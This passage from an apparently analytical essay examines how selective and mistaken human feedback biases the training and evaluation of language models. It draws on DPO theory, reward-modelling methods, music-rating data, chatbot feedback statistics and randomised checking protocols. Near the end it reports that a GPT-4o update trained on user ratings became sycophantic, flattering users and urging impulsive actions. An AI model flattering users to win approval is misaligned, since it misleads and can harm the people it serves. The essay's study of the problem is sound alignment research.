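Some reviewers are good at finding subtle errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that physicians consistently flagged clinical notes with subtle causal inconsistencies that language models often overlooked, such as a treatment recommendation that didn't fit earlier measurements of blood flow. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. If the reviewers introduced no new errors, they removed about 88% of the original ones (1 − 7.8/63.6), a far higher share than in the teaching-video study. One likely reason is that a clinician who dictated a note, or was present at the appointment, already knows what it should say.

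Expertise helps less when people defer to the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

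These figures give a minimum for ρ of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.46. They are minimums because a radiologist who gave the right rating must have rejected the wrong suggestion, but others may have rejected it and chosen another wrong rating. Experience more than doubled the minimum, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The experiment didn't grade the wrong suggestions by how subtle they were, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help.

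None of these studies tests whether experts look first for the mistakes that are common in their field, which could push the reveal ratio above 1. Testing this would require reviewers to choose among several wrong options instead of judging one suggestion.

A simple warning can help people detect errors. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about half of the participants saw a notice that the answers might be inaccurate. They rated both subtle and blatant falsehoods less accurate than the other participants did, and clicked "dislike" more often. The two groups' ratings of correct answers didn't differ significantly.

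AI reviewers can also find errors that people miss. The AI judge in the teaching-video study flagged the DNA replication mistake that all 12 experts accepted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of even the blatant ones. Almost every system caught more blatant errors than subtle ones, so replacing people with AI reviewers would weaken this form of selection but not remove it.

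Combining several systems catches more errors because they miss different ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which combining systems would probably increase.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. The judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* also found missing steps harder to detect than wrong doses or units, and *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially difficult for clinicians to spot. An omission leaves no false statement for a reviewer to reject. If people and AI reviewers both tend to overlook omissions, adding an AI reviewer will correct a company's count of false statements much more than its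 count of omissions.

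## Experiments that train language models on selected feedback

Some recent experiments on training language models varied how bad the rejected answers were. Others simulated selective feedback and tested corrections for it. None of them removed the rejections of subtle errors and then counted how many such errors the trained model made, so the evidence on what happens when overseers select errors by how obvious they are is indirect.

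### How training uses a rejected answer

To train a reward model, developers often ask people to compare two answers. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Minimising this loss pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It gives each answer an implied score,

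r = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model),

and uses these scores in the same loss. The constant β controls how far the new model may move from the original, with smaller values allowing bigger changes. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(r_rejected − r_chosen). This weight starts at 0.5 and is down to 1.8% by the time the chosen answer is ahead by 4. A blatant error that the model has already learned to avoid therefore soon has little left to teach it.

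An answer that appears in no pair adds nothing to either loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO leaves such an answer's probability unchanged. They had in mind excellent answers missing from the data, but the same argument covers errors that nobody rejects. The result can hold exactly only if training adjusts each answer separately. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so learning to avoid one error may also make similar errors less likely.

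Subtle errors may also appear in the data as chosen answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × (share of chosen answers / share of rejected answers)^(1/β).

The table applies this formula, with β = 1, to hypothetical reviewers who recognise blatant errors but can't tell subtle ones from correct answers.

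| Answer | Before training | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 60% | 10% | 62.4% |
| Subtle error | 30% | 36% | 6% | 37.4% |
| Blatant error | 20% | 4% | 84% | 0.2% |

Training nearly eliminates the blatant errors. Correct answers and subtle errors both become more common and stay in their original ratio of five to three. The true error rate falls by a quarter, from 50% to 37.6%, while the errors these reviewers can see fall a hundredfold. Lowering β would not help, because correct answers and subtle errors are both chosen six times as often as they are rejected.

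### Easy and hard rejected answers

Reviewers who reject only obvious errors supply easy negatives, meaning rejected answers that are much worse than the chosen ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues tested how the choice of rejected answer affects training. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five answers. The top-ranked answer was always the chosen one, and the rejected one varied. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and scored answers. Their main measure was the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference system's.

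The win rate was 12.7% before training. Training raised it to 36.5% when the rejected answer was the worst of the five, and to 33.6% when it was the second best. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, the figures were 20.9% and 19.6%. In both cases, using the worst answer as the rejected one worked slightly better, if anything.

The quality of the chosen answer mattered much more than that of the rejected one. When the worst answer was always rejected, choosing the best answer instead of the second-worst raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In a separate comparison, widening the quality gap by changing only the rejected answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7. DPO, with rejected answers from the model in training, beat ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone by less than two points on UltraFeedback (37.6%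 against 35.8%) and by 0.3 on the smaller set.

It may matter more whose errors people reject. When the model's own answers served as the rejected answers in 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. With low-quality chosen answers, the same change added only about two points to the win rate. Users' complaints about a chatbot have this advantage automatically because they concern its own output.

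In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested more extreme rejected answers. They sampled hundreds of answers per prompt from the model itself, scored them with a reward model, and picked answers at set points in the distribution of scores. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 400 samples per prompt. The model's win rate was about 24% before this training.

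| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

Models trained to reject the worst answer scored 7 to 11 points lower than models trained to reject a merely poor one. With 200 samples per prompt and the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one, the gap was 5 points. Training on pairs of nearly equal answers gave even lower scores, although no pairing left a model below its starting score.

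Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm from training on the worst answers to overfitting. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They estimate that the best and worst of 400 answers are about seven standard deviations apart, which is so far that the pair provides little signal. They propose rejecting the worst of five random answers while still choosing the best of the full set.

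The two studies are compatible because the "worst" answer was the worst of five in the first and the worst of hundreds in the second. Easy negatives seem to make little difference until they become absurd, at which point they reduce the benefit of training. By this measure, rejecting ordinary blatant errors does little harm in itself.

Reviewers who miss subtle errors could do more harm through the answers they approve, because they will also choose answers that contain those errors, and the quality of chosen answers mattered most in the first study. In both studies, a reward model had scored every answer, so the chosen ones were good by its standard no matter how bad the rejected ones were. The main measure might not reveal the damage, since an automated judge can miss the same errors. Accuracy on the mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, stayed between 79.0% and 80.8% whichever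 UltraFeedback answer was rejected. That supports the view that easy negatives are fairly harmless, but it doesn't test what happens when the approved answers are wrong.

### Learning from replies that users copy

Product logs usually contain signs of approval, such as copying or sharing a reply, without any explicit rejections. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents a method for such logs called ImplicitRM. It models a copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables:

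copied = preference × action.

A user copies a reply only if she likes it (preference = 1) and is inclined to give feedback on it (action = 1). These two variables create four groups, and only the group where both equal 1 is visible in the log.

| Group | Likes the reply | Inclined to act | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | copied |
| Negative and active | no | yes | not copied |
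| Positive and passive | yes | no | not copied |
| Negative and passive | no | no | not copied |

One network estimates the probability p that a user likes a reply, and another estimates the probability t that she is inclined to act. For a reply that nobody copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

p(1 − t)/(1 − pt).

If p is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this is 43%, so training treats the reply as 43% positive and 57% negative. The method then updates both networks and repeats the calculation.

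The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They converted the ratings to yes or no, kept the labels on only some of the positives, and treated everything else as unlabelled. They compared ImplicitRM with a naive method that counts every uncopied reply as bad and with 14 other methods designed for selected, unlabelled or noisy data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's scores explain.

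| Dataset | Naive method | Best of the other 14 | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The improvement is large over the naive method but only 0.03 to 0.05 over the best alternative. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, one alternative also had a smaller average absolute error.

The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots to be safer. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful requests, an automated judge rated 76.5% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's replies safe after training with the naive reward model. Training with ImplicitRM raised this to 88.3%, and training with the best alternative raised it to 84.1%. On HarmBench, another safety test, the judge rated 83.8% of replies safe with the naive model, 92.6% with ImplicitRM and 90.6% with the best alternative.

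### Testing ImplicitRM's assumptions

ImplicitRM's training loss is provably unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are right. The log can't confirm that they are. Let p be the chance that a user likes a reply and t the chance that they act on a reply they like. As with an error rate and a reveal ratio, the log gives only the product of the two. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of reply, they might like 80% of the replies and copy a quarter of the ones they like, or like 40% and copy half. An uncopied reply has a 75% chance of being good in the first case and a 25% chance in the second. Once the estimates of p and t multiply to 20%, training doesn't change them on average, so the starting values and the design of the networks can influence which pair of estimates it reaches.

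The model also assumes that preference and action are independent once the text of the prompt and reply is known. The simulation breaks this assumption, since simulated users always act when they like a reply and act half the time when they dislike it. This is a weak test because a disliked reply is never copied, so the log is the same whether or not the user was inclined to act. All the liked replies would be copied, but the researchers then hid some of these positives at random to reach a chosen rate.

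As a result, every liked reply had the same chance of appearing as copied, whatever it said. This is the selected-completely-at-random assumption again. The paper criticises older methods for needing it, arguing that users copy factual answers far more readily than casual conversation. The simulation as described therefore contains many hidden positives but none of the variation in how readily users copy replies they like, which ImplicitRM was designed to handle.

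This changes how to read two of the results. When the researchers froze the network that estimates t, R² on UltraFeedback fell from 0.52 to 0.39, which they took as evidence that the chance of acting varies between replies. But freezing the estimate at the wrong constant would also lower R². The naive method's low R² may also partly reflect the scale of its scores. If half the replies are good and users copy half of the good ones, a naive model that perfectly separated good replies from bad would score each good reply 0.5 instead of 1, so its R² would be only 0.5 even though it ranked the replies correctly.

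The safety training compares several answers to the same prompt and standardises their scores, so it depends mostly on how the reward model ranks those answers. An ideal naive reward model should therefore have worked about as well as ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM's gains in safety training presumably come from learning better from limited data, so they aren't evidence that it corrects for users' selective feedback.

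The same model could describe complaints, with complaint = error × report. If users never report subtle errors, the product is zero for replies containing them, just as it is for correct replies. ImplicitRM would then need other evidence to classify those replies as bad.

### Reweighting and noise correction

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, treats selection and noise as separate problems. It corrects for selection by weighting each piece of feedback by one over its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. Users more often rate responses they feel strongly about, so feedback on those responses gets less weight.

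Recommender systems have long reweighted feedback by propensity. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the propensity as the chance of a response given the recorded features of the user and item. Reweighting works if feedback is missing at random given those features. The paper also describes a more cautious approach, which allows the true propensity to differ from the estimate by up to a limit Γ and trains against the worst case within that limit. As with accuracy estimates, neither approach can recover errors that nobody reports.

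The correction for noise replaces the ordinary loss with one that has the right average despite mistaken labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, write out a loss of this kind. Let a be the chance that a good reply gets a bad rating and b the chance that a bad reply gets a good one. If L₁ is the loss from treating the reply as good and L₀ the loss from treating it as bad, the corrected losses are

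rated good: [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀]/(1 − a − b)

rated bad: [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁]/(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a good reply gets the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20%. The L₀ terms cancel in the average, leaving exactly L₁, the loss for a correct label.

The formula requires the true error rates, which the CleanRM researchers say generally can't be worked out from noisy feedback alone. They also argue that the rates vary from reply to reply, because people agree more about whether a reply missed an instruction than about its tone. Their method therefore adds a small set of clean labels and adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected feedback resembles the clean labels on similar text.

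This correction fails if users catch only obvious errors and approve replies whose errors they miss. Suppose they give a good rating to 95% of correct replies and also to 95% of replies with a certain subtle error. Then the ratings contain no information about that error, and the formula divides by zero because a is 0.05 and b is 0.95. The CleanRM paper suggests getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but these help only if someone recognises the error.

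CausalRM's abstract reports safety gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, far above ImplicitRM's relative gains of at most 15.3% and 10.5% over the naive method. The larger percentages are weak evidence that CausalRM is the better method, because percentage gains depend on the starting score. If the scores are shares of safe replies, which can't exceed 100%, CausalRM's comparison models must have scored below about 67% and 75%. The models trained with the naive reward model in the ImplicitRM experiments scored at least 76% and 83%, too high for gains as large as CausalRM's to be possible.

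### When the experimenter chooses the selection rule

A simulation can show whether a correction works when its assumptions hold, and how quickly it fails when they don't. But the experimenter writes the rule for which feedback is hidden, so the results can't show which rule real users follow. The ImplicitRM simulation, for example, hid positive labels at random, without involving real users in the choice.

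The experimenter also has to treat some labels as the truth. ImplicitRM was tested against the datasets' original labels, which came from annotators or, for UltraFeedback, from GPT-4. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. The software flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

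Those low percentages for ImplicitRM's three datasets are reassuring about random mistakes, but less so about errors that annotators consistently overlook, because a consistent mistake doesn't look suspicious. If the original annotators missed a type of subtle error, a reward model that also missed it would score well on the test.

The same paper's training method, SelectiveRM, could make such an omission worse. It leaves out a fixed share of the data, preferentially labels that disagree with those of similar answers. Suppose 100 similar answers contain the same subtle error, and reviewers approve 95 of them and reject five. The method would tend to discard the five correct rejections because they disagree with the other 95 labels.

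Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a more general account of why feedback from one setting may mislead in another, treating preference learning as a problem of causal inference. One danger they identify is causal misidentification, in which a reward model learns to reward the wrong feature of an answer. For example, if careful answers in the data also tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length. Another is confounding by facts about the users. Suppose doctors ask most of the difficult medical questions and rate strictly, while other people ask easier questions and rate generously. A reward model trained without data on who gave each rating may learn to score answers to difficult questions lower.

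Reweighting by the text alone wouldn't fix the second problem, because the missing variable is a fact about the user, but recording users' professions might. When users report only the errors that are obvious to them, the selection is harder to correct this way, because a developer would need to record whether each user could have recognised each error.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* supports part of this concern. It uses several real-world datasets to show that models fine-tuned directly on historical outcomes can learn spurious correlations. Its proposed method, DeconfoundLM, removes only the effects of known confounders from the reward.

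A more direct experiment would let real reviewers choose which of a model's replies to judge, from a set of replies to questions with known answers. One copy of the model would train on the reviewers' verdicts, and another on an equal number of correct verdicts on randomly chosen replies. Comparing how often each copy made subtle errors would measure the combined harm from selective and mistaken feedback. A third copy, trained on correct verdicts for only the replies that reviewers chose to judge, would separate the two effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend targeted interventions in how developers collect preferences, because observational data have limits that a better training loss can't remove.

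## Records of user ratings from deployed systems

Users decide what to rate, and the ratings alone can't show how they decided. The clearest field evidence comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, which let listeners rate songs from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) compared the ratings that listeners chose to give with ratings of songs drawn at random.

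### Chosen and random music ratings

Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player. Each listener rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 and could play a 30-second clip of each one first. The researchers then looked up the ratings these listeners had already given to songs in the pool. Their main comparison covers 5,400 participants who had at least ten such ratings.

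*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes how 2,361 of the users rated songs they chose and songs picked at random. When users chose the songs, one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common. When the songs were random, each rating was less common than the one below it. Very few random songs got four or five stars, and these ratings were many times rarer than for the chosen songs.

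The random sample makes the selection measurable because it shows what people think of songs in general, which ordinary feedback does not. For each star level, the analyst can calculate

over-representation = share of chosen ratings / share of random ratings.

Suppose five-star ratings made up 20% of the ratings for songs listeners chose to rate and 4% of the ratings for randomly selected songs, while one-star ratings made up 30% and 60%. Dividing the first share by the second gives 5 for five-star ratings and 0.5 for one-star ratings. Listeners would then be ten times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as a song they would give one star.

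This calculation is valid only if people rate a song the same way in both settings. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song in both, and the two ratings agreed well. But these were all songs the listener had already chosen to rate, so the check can't show whether a 30-second clip is enough to judge an unfamiliar song.

Marlin and colleagues also asked listeners how often they rated songs. For songs they loved, 94% answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. These answers suggest that listeners rate loved songs only slightly more often than hated ones, a difference too small to explain a many-fold gap in high ratings. Much of the gap probably arose earlier, because the station learned to play songs that each listener liked. A chatbot company usually wants to know about the replies it sent, so it only needs to consider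 how users decide which ones to rate.

If the station picked songs using only ratings already on record, its part of the selection depended on observed data, and the missing ratings could still be missing at random. Marlin and colleagues therefore say that the difference between the distributions is not conclusive evidence against the missing-at-random assumption. They find it compelling when combined with the survey, in which 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

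Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call the low rate for neutral songs an "apathy effect" and explain it by incentives. Rating songs was listeners' only control over the station, so they had a reason to rate songs they wanted to hear more or less often, but not songs they didn't care about. Marlin and colleagues expect the form of the bias to vary with the incentives a system creates. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply doesn't give the user similar control over later replies, so the LaunchCast pattern may not apply to chatbot ratings.

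### What recommender research built on the comparison

Yahoo released the data to researchers. The part covering songs that users chose to rate contains about 300,000 ratings by 15,400 users, or roughly 2% of the possible user-song pairs. Researchers had usually tested a recommender by hiding some of these self-selected ratings and predicting them. Marlin and colleagues explain the flaw in this test with an extreme case. If users only record five-star ratings, a system that predicts five stars for everything will make no errors on the hidden ratings, even if users would give every unrated item one star. About 90% of YouTube's ratings at the time were five stars, which is close to this case.

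With the random ratings, researchers could train models on songs users chose to rate and test them on songs users didn't choose. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested two models in which the chance that a user rates a song depends on the rating's value. Both predicted ratings for the random songs and ranked them better than standard methods did. *not-MIWAE* (2020) applied the same idea to a neural network, and its predicted ratings matched the distribution of the random ratings more closely than those of a version that ignored selection. In Coat, another dataset with the same design, 290 online workers rated coats they picked themselves and then 16 coats picked at random, according to *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019).

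Some methods also train on random ratings. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu et al., 2023) combines a large set of selected ratings with a much smaller random set. Its analysis shows that the method's approximation becomes more reliable as the random set grows.

Earlier corrections assume that the system will later face the same user-item pairs that appear in its training data. *Unveiling Extraneous Sampling Bias with Data Missing-Not-At-Random* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the two sets of pairs overlap little or not at all, the standard doubly robust estimator is biased even if its estimates of the response probabilities and prediction errors are correct. Zheng and colleagues propose a version that targets the wider population from which both sets come. This problem seems to apply to chatbots, since next month's conversations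 will not be the ones that users rated this month.

### A chatbot with 34% positive feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, report that only 34% of the feedback on a deployed chatbot was positive, although its true quality was an estimated 83%. Their source is an earlier disclosure that Morandi wrote with Gupta, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025).

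The two percentages imply how unevenly users responded. If every rating is accurate, the earlier formula for k, the factor by which dissatisfied users are likelier to respond, gives

83/17 = (34/66) × k,

so k is about 9.5.

The 83% estimate deserves caution because Morandi and Viswanathan call it a "recovered" quality, which suggests that it came from a correction method rather than from people checking a random sample of replies. They also say that the core of the disclosed method is the simplest model in their new paper. That model assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often within each topic, and it corrects only for some topics drawing more feedback than others. If it produced the 83%, the factor of 9.5 reflects differences between topics, with the worst topics attracting the most ratings. If dissatisfied users were also more likely to respond within a topic,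 the true figure would be above 83%.

The same disclosure is the source for their statement that users of deployed language models rate between 0.5% and 5% of interactions. That is about as sparse as the music and film data, where Marlin and colleagues put the typical share of recorded ratings at 1% to 5%. (The JD.com customer-service experiment can't supply a real response rate, because a language model simulated who responded.)

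### Where the correction gets its information

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their corrections on UltraFeedback, counting an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the 49% of answers that fitted none of them. Of the remaining 10,232 answers, 62.5% were good. They then simulated users whose ratings were always accurate. Satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a chosen maximum.

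The table shows how far each estimate was from the true 62.5%, in percentage points. The second column gives the median factor implied by the simulation's rule. The last two columns refer to a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data.

| Maximum factor | Median factor | Raw average | Reweighting by topic | Weak priors on response rates | Informative priors on response rates |
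|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the raw average is off by 25 to 43 points across this range, but in the detailed results the error is 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often. The paper's other headline figure, an error of 22 to 33 points for models without informative priors, applies only to a maximum factor of 10. With informative priors, the error stays between 4 and 13 points throughout.

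The improvement comes from the priors, not the feedback. Each topic supplies two counts for three unknowns, as in the earlier example of 30 ratings on 1,000 replies, so many combinations of values fit the counts. The informative priors favor combinations in which satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The 7% is exactly the average in the simulation, and the 2.5 is close to the median factor in the two middle rows, where the method does best. In the top row, where the true factor is 1, the method does worse than the raw average.

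Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to set the priors from their own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They assume that about half of all replies are good, then set k to the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up and the response rate of satisfied users to twice the rate of thumbs-up per reply. But an estimate based on these values will reproduce the 50% assumption, whatever the counts. For the deployed system, k would be 66/34, or about 1.9, and (34/66) × 1.9 gives one good reply for every bad one, or 50%.

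They deny that this is circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality. The priors work fairly well when the true figure is 62.5%. If the true figure were 83%, with the same k in every topic, k would have to be 9.5, which is about 2.6 standard deviations from the centre of its prior. The estimate would then combine a prior centred in the wrong place with data that can't determine the answer.

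The method does at least report a lot of uncertainty. In 50 repeated simulations at a maximum factor of 10, its 95% interval always contained the truth, but the median width was 40 percentage points. In the main run, the interval was 38% to 72%.

Topics can supply real information if the response rates are the same in all of them. Marlin's doctoral thesis recounts a proof of this by the statistician Glonek. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 0.9% of replies about cooking and a thumbs-down to 1%, while for tax law the figures are 0.6% and 4%. If a is one divided by the response rate of satisfied users, and b is the same for dissatisfied users, then the good and bad replies in each topic must add up to 100%:

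0.009a + 0.010b = 1

0.006a + 0.040b = 1.

With topic as the shadow variable, the only solution is a = 100 and b = 10, so satisfied users respond 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. This means 90% of the cooking replies and 60% of the tax replies are good.

A modest difference in response rates between topics makes the estimate wrong. If dissatisfied tax users respond 5% of the time instead of 10%, they give a thumbs-down to 2% of replies, and the same calculation gives 75% and 50% as the shares of good replies. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a model that assumes the same response rates for every topic on their simulated users, whose rates differed by topic. It overestimated quality by 22 points at a maximum factor of 10.

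### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

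User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good, and so were those of most of OpenAI's internal evaluations, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

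The episode shows that ratings from a deployed system can favour a change that its developer soon judges harmful, but it doesn't show that selective responding was the cause. OpenAI published no response rates and no ratings from a random sample of conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether users who rated replies differed from those who didn't. Users in general may have liked the agreeable replies when they read them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, points towards this explanation. It says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

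In a hypothetical comparison, each version sends 10,000 replies. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of good replies and 2% of flattering but harmful ones, and a thumbs-down to 10% of plain mistakes.

| | Good | Plain mistakes | Flattering but harmful | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| New version | 8,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 108 | 60 | 64% |

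The new version is worse but gets better ratings. Assigning users to versions at random doesn't prevent this, because users still decide which replies to rate. Having them all rate every reply by the same standards wouldn't prevent it either. The new version would still win by 94% to 90%, because users approve of the flattering replies. To correct this, the company needs both more complete ratings and a better judge of the replies.

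OpenAI's remedies mostly supplement user ratings with other evaluations. The company said it would test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to expert testers, even when user metrics look good.

### When complaints are common and errors still go unreported

The Cisco figures suggest that raw ratings make a chatbot look worse than it is, whereas the experiments with reviewers suggest that unreported errors make it look better than it is. Both effects can occur in the same system, because dissatisfied users may be the most likely to respond, while many users who receive wrong answers are satisfied.

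Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 600 are correct, 300 contain subtle errors that users miss, and 100 contain blatant errors that they notice. Users who notice nothing wrong give a thumbs-up 1% of the time, and those who see a blatant error give a thumbs-down 10% of the time. The company gets 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 47% of its feedback is positive, which is 13 points below the 60% of replies that are correct.

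An analyst who knew both response rates could correct for them perfectly and find that 90% of users were satisfied. That figure is accurate for satisfaction but overstates correctness by 30 points. The uncorrected figure was closer to the share of correct replies only because the excess complaints happened to offset some of the unreported errors. The 83% for the deployed system also estimates how many replies users would call satisfactory. If a fifth of those replies contained errors that users didn't notice, only 66% of all replies would be correct.

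The balance between the two biases can also shift from one version of a model to the next. Suppose an update to the hypothetical chatbot turns 70 of the 100 blatant errors into subtle ones and changes nothing else. At the same response rates, the company would get about 10 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down. The positive share would rise from 47% to 76%, which is 16 points higher than the share of questions the chatbot answered correctly, still 60%.

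## Collection methods that randomise which option is checked

User ratings and volunteered rejections are biased because people choose what to judge. A developer can remove that choice by having a computer randomly pick which option they check. Yin and colleagues based their protocol on this idea.

### One random option per question

The protocol assigns each of a question's K options to a specialist in the relevant field. For each question, a computer draws one option at random, and that option's specialist says whether it is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one. The chest-pain question would go to a cardiologist if the computer drew "heart attack", and to the dermatologist only if it drew "ringworm".

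Each option has a 1/K chance of being drawn. If option k is right, a no can only follow a draw of one of the others, which together have a probability of (K−1)/K. Therefore

Pr(Ȳ = j | Y = k, the specialist says no) = (1/K) / ((K−1)/K) = 1/(K−1).

Drawing the option at random satisfies the uniform selection assumption, and the specialists' habits can't change this because they never choose an option. As long as they always answer, and answer correctly, the reveal ratio ρ is 1 for every model, including one that makes only plausible mistakes. The draw also doesn't depend on the question's content, so the questions answered yes and those answered no are both random samples of the whole set.

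The protocol is best suited to questions whose options belong to different fields. If all four options are heart conditions, four cardiologists would have to divide them up, and each might find her own option as hard to rule out as the others. Many exam questions offer four answers to the same calculation, so no expert specialises in any one option. Yin and colleagues list overlapping fields among the problems that a more robust version of the protocol would have to handle.

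### What a random check costs

The accuracy estimator counts each hit (a rejection of the model's answer) as K−1 errors, so it also magnifies chance variation in the number of hits. With n complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels therefore takes

(1 + (K−2)/A) × n

complementary ones. That is about 3.9n with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71n with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the factor falls towards K−1.

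The yes answers reduce this loss. In 1,000 checks on four-option questions, about 250 answers are yes and 750 are no. Each yes counts as one ordinary label. At 70% accuracy, the 750 noes are worth 194 ordinary labels, for a total of about 444. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, 1,000 checks are worth only about 76 ordinary labels, 63 of them from yes answers. Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of label by weighting each estimate by one over its variance, or by maximum likelihood, which gives nearly the same results.

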